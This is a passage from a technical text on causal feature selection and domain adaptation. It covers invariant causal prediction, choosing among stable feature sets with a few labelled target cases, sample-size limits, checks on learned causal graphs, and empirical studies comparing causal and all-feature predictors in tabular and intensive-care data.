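
Suppose there are two source environments, which differ only in the average of X₁. Every feature set with X₁ then passes the test, and every set without it fails. Invariant causal prediction returns the intersection of the eight accepted sets, which is {X₁}.

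X₁ is a cause of Y, as the method guarantees, but it does not separate Y from the target's shift, because X₂ also affects Y and the mean of X₂ has changed. This problem could not be detected from the two sources, since X₂ had the same distribution in both.

| Features | Stable in the target | Target risk | t = 0 | t = 1.2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | No | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.44 | 11.00 |
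| X₁, X₂ | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | Yes | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁, X₃, X₄ | No | 2/5 + t²/25 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| All four | No | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.33 |

With all four features, the source-trained predictor is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. Its error in the target is (U − U₃ − U₄ − t)/3, which has a mean square of (3 + t²)/9. With only X₁, X₂ and X₄, the predictor is (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2 and its error is (U − U₄)/2, which has a mean square of 1/2 and does not depend on t. The two risks are equal when t = √(3/2), or about 1.22. For smaller shifts, the developer would do better to ignore the graph and use all four features.

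The set {X₁, X₃, X₄} is unstable and leaves out a cause of Y, but it has the lowest target risk of all eight accepted sets for t between about 0.97 and 1.58. This is because the shift in X₂ raises the outcome while the shift in X₃ raises the prediction, so their effects on the prediction error partly cancel.

The best predictor for a particular target may therefore be unstable. Kostin and colleagues prove that in some linear models, even if the developer knows the graph and the shift set, any of the 2ᵈ feature sets could be the best, depending on how far each feature shifts. The sufficient invariance collection only guarantees a match for the best stable set. Their procedure always adds the full feature set to the candidates, which covers the case where the shift is small.

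### Discarding and averaging

The procedure uses the labelled target cases twice, to guard against useless source data and to choose among the candidates.

1. Fit a linear regression on the source data for each candidate feature set.
2. Split the labelled target cases in half, and fit a regression on the first half alone. Discard every source-trained model whose predictions for these cases are too far from those of this target-only model. If no model is left, return the target-only model.
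3. On the second half, combine the remaining models into a weighted average that favours those with lower errors.
4. Discard every model whose predictions are too far from the average's, and return to step 3. When no more models drop out, return the average. If all of them drop out at once, return the one that was closest to the average.

"Too far" means a mean squared difference of more than C₁(d + log(1/α))/n in step 2 and more than C₂(log M + log(1/α))/n in step 4. Here α is the failure probability the developer accepts, M is the number of remaining models, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

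Step 2 protects against negative transfer, where using source data gives worse predictions than ignoring them. This can happen if the mechanism of the outcome itself has changed, so that no candidate is stable.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases is simpler than averaging the candidates, but it can add an error of order √(log M/n), compared with (log M)/n for suitable averaging methods. With M = 8 candidates and n = 50 labelled cases, the two terms are about 0.20 and 0.04, before constants.

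*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the simpler approach for discrete variables. In one example, the features are three digits, and the outcome is a noisy difference of two of them, X₁ − X₂ in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target. The subtraction is the same in both environments, but no feature set that predicts the outcome well is stable. The procedure therefore tries every ordered choice of features in both environments, so that X₁ in the source can be matched with X₃ in the target. This gives at most 98 predictors, and the procedure keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out target cases. For K sources and d features, the search adds an error of order √(K d log d/n).

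### How many labels it takes

The guarantee concerns excess risk, which is the amount by which a predictor's target risk exceeds that of the best linear predictor for the target. Let ε* be the excess risk of the best candidate, and let Δ be the gap between another candidate's risk and the best one's. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of their procedure is at most the smaller of

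C(d + log(1/α))/n and ε* + Δₘₐₓ + 3r.

The expression on the left is the usual bound for a regression on the target cases alone, so the procedure never does much worse than it would by ignoring the sources. On the right, r is the error from limited source data and shrinks to zero as those data grow. Δₘₐₓ is the largest gap too small for the procedure to detect, meaning at most a constant times ε* + r + (log M + log(1/α))/n, where M is the number of models that survive step 2. If every gap is larger than this, Δₘₐₓ is zero, and with unlimited source data the procedure does as well as the best candidate.

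For two candidates, the developer therefore needs roughly 1/Δ labelled target cases. The difference between the candidates' average errors on n cases has a random error of about √(v/n), where v is roughly proportional to the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the better candidate is the best linear predictor, this mean squared difference equals Δ. The gap Δ then exceeds the random error, about √(Δ/n), once n exceeds roughly 1/Δ.

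This rule requires ε* to be small compared with Δ or with 1/n. Two mediocre candidates can make very different predictions yet have almost the same risk. Then v stays large as the gap shrinks, and the number of cases needed grows like 1/Δ².

No other method can improve on the order of 1/Δ in general. Kostin and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to two equally common groups of patients. The average outcome is √Δ in both groups in the source, but in the target it falls to zero in one of them, and the developer does not know which. One candidate predicts √Δ for the first group and zero for the second, and the other does the reverse, so their risks differ by Δ. If the noise has variance 1 and Δ is 0.01, even the best possible test often picks the wrong candidate.

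| Labelled target cases | Chance of picking the wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 45% |
| 100 (equal to 1/Δ) | 31% |
| 1,100 | 5% |

The number of labelled target cases needed is therefore on the order of 1/Δ, and a developer who wants to be confident needs several times that many. This limit also applies to methods that average the candidates. In a similar example, Kostin and colleagues show that with up to 3/(28Δ) cases, any method has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with probability at least 3/8.

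But the loss from choosing the wrong one of two such candidates is only Δ, which is at most of order 1/n when n cases are too few to tell them apart.

Large shifts make unstable candidates easier to detect. For linear models without latent confounders, Kostin and colleagues prove that if the target adds amounts of size t to the shifted variables, the risk of every separating set stays the same. The risk of every other set grows in proportion to t², except for special parameter values. About 1/t² labels are therefore enough to identify the unstable candidates, provided that n also meets the theorem's minimum. In the four-feature example, however, a large t does not help the developer choose between {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}, because both are stable and the gap between them is always 1/2.

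The minimum number of labelled target cases is of order d log(d/α), however large the gaps are. For d = 10 features and α = 0.05, this is about 53 cases before constants. A regression on target data alone would need on the order of d/ε cases to reach an excess risk of ε, which is 1,000 cases for ε = 0.01. Choosing among the candidates takes far fewer cases to reach the same excess risk only if one of them already achieves it.

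Kostin and colleagues also simulated the four-feature example with 1,000 source cases and only four or eight labelled target cases, fewer than the theorem requires. They compared the full-knowledge collection, the eight sets that pass on the sources, and all 16 sets. With all three collections, the risk was about the same as that of the predictor with all features for small shifts, and the same as that of {X₁, X₂, X₄} for large shifts. At medium shifts, four labels were too few to reject the unstable sets, so the procedure did worse than {X₁, X₂, X₄}, and it did worse still with larger collections. Eight labels reduced the problem considerably. Causal knowledge therefore helped most when shifts were large enough to do harm but too small to detect with a few labels.

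### Tests on a light tunnel and on gene activity

In one experiment, Kostin and colleagues used the light tunnel from Kühne and colleagues' study. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) presents the device and proposes the task of predicting one light sensor's reading from the other variables. The experiment used nine variables and three source environments with 10,000 measurements each. One source was normal operation, and the other two each had an intervention on a variable excluded from the data. The target had a different intervention, which caused a strong shift. The candidates were all feature sets that passed the invariance test on the sources.

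Regression on the pooled sources had the largest mean absolute error on 6,000 held-out target cases, averaged over 50 runs. Anchor regression, which penalises differences between the environments' average errors, had the second largest error, and prediction from the features that invariant causal prediction returned had the third. The new procedure had a low error even with few labelled cases, and with more of them it also did better than choosing the candidate with the lowest target error.

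The gene data were less favourable to causal methods. They come from experiments on a human cell line, each of which suppresses one gene. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes, chose one at random as the outcome and used the other nine as features. They used the untreated cells and three randomly chosen experiments as sources, and the experiment with the largest shift as the target.

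No feature set passed the invariance test, even when the researchers tested smaller groups of environments. They attribute this to strong confounding by the many genes not in the data, and possibly to nonlinear relations. Because no set passed, invariant causal prediction could only predict a constant. Their own procedure used all 512 feature sets as candidates, with 5 to 60 labelled target cases, 62 held-out cases and 20 runs.

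Causal knowledge excluded none of the candidates on the gene data, so any gain there comes from the target labels and the averaging. The smallest samples are also a severe test, because five cases are too few to fit a regression on nine features, and with 512 candidates the term (log M)/n is larger than 1.

In a further experiment, Kostin and colleagues estimated the brightness of the tunnel's light source from camera images. The candidates were 21 linear models rather than feature sets, trained on the output of CLIP, an existing image-recognition network, using different combinations of three source environments and three training methods. Over five runs, only their procedure moved successfully from the best candidate's error towards the target-only model's as labels accumulated. Choosing the candidate with the lowest target error led to negative transfer.

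These experiments support the procedure more than the theorem. Kostin and colleagues set C₁ and C₂ to an estimate of the noise variance because this worked best in practice, although the theorem may require larger values. They also used a form of averaging that achieves the fast rate in expectation but not always with high probability. The target had a strong shift in both the sensor and gene experiments, and the theory predicts the largest benefit in that setting.

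### Where the guarantee applies

The theorem covers linear predictors with squared loss, when features and outcomes stay within fixed bounds. Some averaging methods allow unbounded noise if extreme values are rare enough, but their error bound has an extra factor of log n. A developer could apply the theorem to a diagnosis coded as 0 or 1, but only with linear regression, not logistic regression or a neural network. The labelled cases must also be a random sample from the target, so the theorem does not apply if a hospital confirms diagnoses only in its sickest patients.

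Unlike a certificate derived from the graph, the guarantee does not depend on the graph being correct, because the theorem holds for any list of feature sets. If a wrong graph leads the developer to leave out all the stable sets, the best candidate may be poor, but the comparison with the target-only model still limits the damage.

Target labels can also be used to correct a model, as well as to choose among fixed candidates. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear models in which the outcome causes the features. They use source data and unlabelled target data to learn what the environments share, then use the labelled cases to correct only the part that has shifted. The number of labels needed depends on how many dimensions the shift acts in, which may be far smaller than the number of features. A developer who is unsure about the type of shift can correct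 several different starting models and choose among the results with a small labelled validation set. The number of validation labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models.

Hospital data suggest that the value of source data also changes with n for nonlinear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases to predict circulatory and kidney failure with linear models and decision trees. With very few patients from the target hospital, a model trained only on the other databases performed best. With more, refitting that model to the target's patients worked better. Once the target had enough data of its own, the other databases added nothing.

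## Checking the predictor and recognising failure

A hospital with no diagnoses of its own has to trust a certificate, which is a proof based on a learned graph and a list of assumptions. If the graph is wrong or the target violates an assumption, the predictor can fail even if the proof is valid.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The circle marks in a PAG represent uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Certification accounts for this uncertainty by requiring the predictor to be stable in every graph in the equivalence class.

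Sampling error is a separate problem. With a finite number of patients, some independence tests give wrong results, and FCI may return the PAG of a class that does not contain the true graph. This error is not visible in the PAG, because a missing edge looks the same whether its test used 200 patients or 200,000. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) notes that most non-Bayesian methods return a single graph or a single equivalence class without measuring this error.

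Adding patients reduces sampling error without resolving the circles. Medical knowledge or data from a new environment can resolve a circle, though the old tests may remain just as unreliable.

### A shift too small to detect

Suppose a feature set predicts Y with noise of standard deviation 1. The context also affects Y directly, so among patients with the same features, Y averages 0.1 higher in the second context than in the first. The feature set is therefore unstable. The developer has 200 cases from each context.

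The difference between the average prediction errors in the two contexts has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives a statistic with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A 5% test rejects stability if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 17% of samples. In the other 83%, the developer accepts the unstable set.

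Now suppose the target has the same kind of shift but much larger, so that Y is 3 higher than predicted. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, an increase of nine times the noise variance.

| Cases per context | Chance of detecting the 0.1 shift, 1% test | 5% test | 20% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| 500 | 16% | 35% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 60% | 81% | 94% |

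Mooij and colleagues used the 1% level in their simulations. A test at the 20% level misses fewer shifts but wrongly rejects one stable set in five. It makes sense to run the tests at several levels and to be suspicious of a feature set that passes only at the lowest.

A confidence interval is more informative than a passed test. If the estimated difference between the sources is 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The test finds no significant difference, but a developer who thinks the target could differ ten times as much as the sources do cannot rule out a shift of 3.

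Labelled target cases are far more efficient here. With four of them, the average error would be about 3 with a standard error of 0.5, which is easy to detect. The 400 source cases are uninformative because the shift among them is very small.

### Other failures and their signs

**Cancelling effects** make the tests misleading at any sample size. In the earlier example, opposite shifts in two features, here called A and B, leave the distribution of Y unchanged. Suppose that A and B vary independently within each hospital. In FCI's tests, Y is independent of the hospital label E with nothing held fixed, so FCI orients A and B as colliders between E and Y. The resulting PAG contains A ↔ Y ↔ B. It implies that the empty set is stable and {A, B} is not, when the reverse is true.

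The PAG implies that E and Y are dependent given A and B, but a test on the data would find them independent, which is a warning that the PAG may be wrong. FCI never runs this test because it stops testing a pair once it has found one set that separates them. The developer can run it afterwards and check other implications of the graph near the outcome in the same way.

When the sources lack a shift that occurs in the target, too many feature sets may pass the invariance test. Peters and colleagues note that if all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every feature set satisfies their invariance condition. A developer who expects treatment habits to vary, but finds no edge between the hospital label and any treatment, should suspect that the sources are too alike. Data on the target's features can reveal a new shift before any outcomes are known, and the developer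 may then have to abstain.

If the mechanism of the outcome Y shifts directly between source environments and the tests are powerful enough, no feature set passes and the PAG has an edge between E and Y. A hidden confounder that varies between environments can produce the same pattern, and may have done so in Kostin and colleagues' gene data. If the mechanism of Y changes only in the target, the source data contain no sign of it.

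**Selection into the sample.** Suppose that the second hospital's database keeps every patient with pneumothorax but only half of the others. The risk among recorded patients rises from 40% to 57% for the injured and from 10% to 18% for the uninjured, although no mechanism has changed. The odds of disease double in both groups, and a constant factor like this is a sign of selection on the outcome. But if every source uses the same rule, the relation is the same in all of them, so the tests pass even though the predictor overstates the risk for patients in general. The developer has to read the databases' inclusion rules to discover this.

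**Target values outside the source range.** A stable relation is of little use for values that no source covers. Suppose that the average of Y given X is X² everywhere, and that the sources cover X evenly from 0 to 1. The best straight line is X − 1/6, which fits the sources well. At X = 3 it predicts 2.8, while the true average is 9. A decision tree would predict about 1, because tree models give constant predictions outside the training range, as Londschien and colleagues explain. The developer can count the target cases outside the source range without knowing their outcomes, but should also look for unusual combinations of values that are each common on their own.

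### Repeating the analysis

Refitting on resampled data shows how much a certificate depends on particular patients. The developer draws perhaps 100 samples with replacement within each environment, learns a PAG from each, and counts the PAGs under which the chosen feature set is certified. This count is more useful than a comparison of whole graphs, which may differ in many edges irrelevant to the outcome.

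However, the count is easy to misread because each resample carries the error of the original sample plus its own. A 5% test therefore rejects even a truly stable set in about 17% of resamples on average. For the set with the 0.1 shift and 200 cases per context, the figure is about 27%, so resampling would hardly distinguish the two sets. It also cannot reveal a problem that all resamples share, such as a common selection rule.

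Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2018), in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, suggest another idea that can serve as a check. When a graph allows several ways of calculating the same causal effect, the estimates should agree in large samples if the graph is correct, but they need not agree if it is wrong. In the linear version of the aspirin example, a developer could estimate the direct effect of aspirin on pain by regressing pain on aspirin and cancer, with or without asbestos exposure. The coefficient on aspirin should be −1 in both regressions. Oates and colleagues also warn that causal discovery is difficult to validate with the data at hand, because its assumptions may poorly describe the system that produced the data.

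A harder test is to set aside a whole environment, learn the PAG and choose the predictor using only the others, and only then check the predictor against the outcomes in the environment set aside. The I-SPEC hospital study did not do this, since it learned its PAG from all three hospitals' data.

To check stability, the developer should refit a model with the same features in the held-out environment and compare its predictions with the original model's. If the relation is stable and both models have plenty of data, their predictions will be nearly the same. This comparison works only for feature sets, because an interventional predictor can differ from the refitted model even if it is correct. The error in the held-out environment is a poor measure of stability by itself. In the pneumothorax example, the injury predictor's error was higher at the second hospital although the risk given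 injury had not changed.

### Confidence sets for causal orderings

Wang and colleagues developed a formal way to measure sampling error when there are no latent confounders. A causal ordering lists the variables so that none of them affects an earlier one. They assume that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the noise terms are independent. Their method finds all the orderings that the data do not rule out:

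1. Take an ordering and regress each variable on all those before it.
2. Test whether the regression errors are independent of the earlier variables, as they should be if the ordering is correct.
3. Discard the ordering if the combined test rejects it at level α.
4. Repeat this for the other orderings, skipping any whose first few variables are already in an order that failed.

For α = 5%, the resulting set contains any given correct ordering with probability at least 95% as the sample grows. If the set is empty, the model is probably wrong, for example because of a latent confounder.

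The errors of a linear regression are always uncorrelated with its input variables, so the test must detect dependence other than correlation. Wrong orderings produce such dependence if the relations are nonlinear or the noise is not Gaussian. With linear relations and Gaussian noise, the guarantee still holds, but the method has almost no power to reject wrong orderings.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to daily stock returns in 12 industries. The 95% confidence set contained roughly 10,600 of the 479 million possible orderings, and utilities came first in all of them. A standard algorithm's single best ordering placed manufacturing before chemicals, which would mean that chemicals had no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect includes zero, but also the ranges from 0.27 to 0.41 and from 0.98 to 1.09.

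Prediction depends only on which features an ordering places before the outcome, Y. In a correct ordering, those features include all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects. They form a stable set if there are no latent confounders and the mechanism of Y does not change. So if the same features precede Y in every surviving ordering, the developer can be about 95% confident that this set is stable. If the orderings disagree, each gives a candidate set, and a few labelled target cases can help choose among them.

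*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, adds that the guarantee is pointwise. It holds for each fixed data-generating process as the sample grows, so the sample size required may depend on the process. The survey also notes that narrowing the result to sets of direct causes would require further error control. Using all the features before Y avoids this problem. The method still cannot replace a PAG in hospital data, where latent confounders are likely and a yes-or-no diagnosis does not fit the model of a function plus independent noise.

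### Do causal features predict better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared feature sets on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's data is divided into domains, such as US regions for predicting income. Drawing on published research, they labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A broader group, called arguably causal, adds features that plausibly affect the outcome. Of the 23 features for income, four are causal and 15 arguably causal.

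Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and selected among them by accuracy in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five tasks had features that they regarded as effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

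These results are strong evidence against choosing features only because they are causes, but weaker evidence about certified predictors. The researchers chose the feature groups by judgement and did not test them for stability. A stable set can also include effects of the outcome. In some tasks, the domain may affect the outcome. In the hypertension task, the domains are categories of body mass index, and Nastl and Hardt list obesity among the possible causes of hypertension.

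Nastl and Hardt also tried causal discovery algorithms. Invariant causal prediction was applicable to six tasks, but it rejected every feature set in four and identified causes in only one. FCI ran on 14 tasks and identified a direct cause in one, where it marked high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt had classified high blood pressure as an effect. The experiment shows that FCI recovered little of the causal structure around these outcomes. It does not test certification, because they used only the features that FCI marked as causes, and a PAG can certify a feature set even when it shows no definite cause of the outcome.

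Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the causal labels and the data did not match the theory. They examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many of the others. They concluded that some labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

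They also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for several other features, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. If r is independent of x and has mean zero, and b·r has variance B, the errors follow from the equation:

| Mean squared error | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature only | 1 + B | 1 + B/4 | 1 + B |
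| All features | 1 | 1 + B/4 | 1 + 4B |

Leaving r out is better only if the relation between r and the outcome loses more than half its strength. This may be why predictors using all features did best in the real tasks, if the shifts there were mild. The simulation is an odd illustration of causal theory, though, because r appears in the equation for y. Changing s therefore alters the mechanism of the outcome, which most stability guarantees exclude.

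*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) examines when a benchmark can reveal the value of causal features. One condition is that non-causal correlations reverse between domains. By that standard, benchmarks with mild shifts cannot show whether causal features are valuable.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on hidden confounders. If an unrecorded variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between domains, there may be no stable feature set. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can still help if it reflects the hidden variable. Including it makes the relation between features and outcome more similar across domains, though not necessarily identical. Certification does not measure this improvement,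 because it only checks whether a feature set separates the context from the outcome.

They compared Nastl and Hardt's feature groups on eight of the benchmark datasets.

| Average accuracy in new domains | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
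| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The last three methods are designed to cope with shifts between domains. Most of the gain comes from adding features beyond the small causal group. Then using all features helped two of the five methods and slightly hurt the other three. These results are averages over random settings rather than results from tuned models, so the small differences may not mean much.

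The evidence that hidden confounders caused the shifts is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding because several distributions changed at once, but a context that directly affects both the features and the outcome would produce the same pattern. Most of their estimates of how far the relation changed also exceed the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

Kostin and colleagues give two general reasons why ordinary training on pooled data often beats methods based on invariance. The source data usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in a particular target. Better discovery methods would help only with the first problem.

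### Small gains in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues' intensive-care study tests a softer form of stability. Anchor regression keeps all the features and chooses the coefficients β that minimise the squared error plus a penalty:

Σₑ [Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) nₑ r̄ₑ²],

where nₑ is the number of observations in environment e and r̄ₑ is the average prediction error there. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and a larger γ brings the average errors closer to zero in every environment. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for decision trees.

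The researchers treated six of the nine databases as similar and tested on each after training on the other five. They tested on the remaining three after training on all six. One of these three covers children, another covers only patients with suspected infection, and the third has sparser records.

One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a favourable γ, the tree version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on the children's database. To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a new model would need to match the external one. On some databases, the best γ roughly doubled that number. On the children's database, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external model, even with the best γ.

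Anchor regression is less sensitive than a PAG to a false exogeneity assumption. Londschien and colleagues tried using diagnosis codes in place of the database label, although hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition affects them. The penalty still improved predictions for some databases. With the same false assumption, FCI could draw wrong arrowheads and certify an unstable set. But anchor regression does not certify predictors as stable, and the researchers did not learn a graph, so their results do not show whether certified predictors would have done better or worse.

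The study also shows a limit of testing on held-out environments. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one of the six similar databases at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for those six but too small for the other three. Testing on a held-out hospital works well for targets that differ from the sources about as much as that hospital does, but it may give false reassurance about a target that differs more, such as a children's ward.
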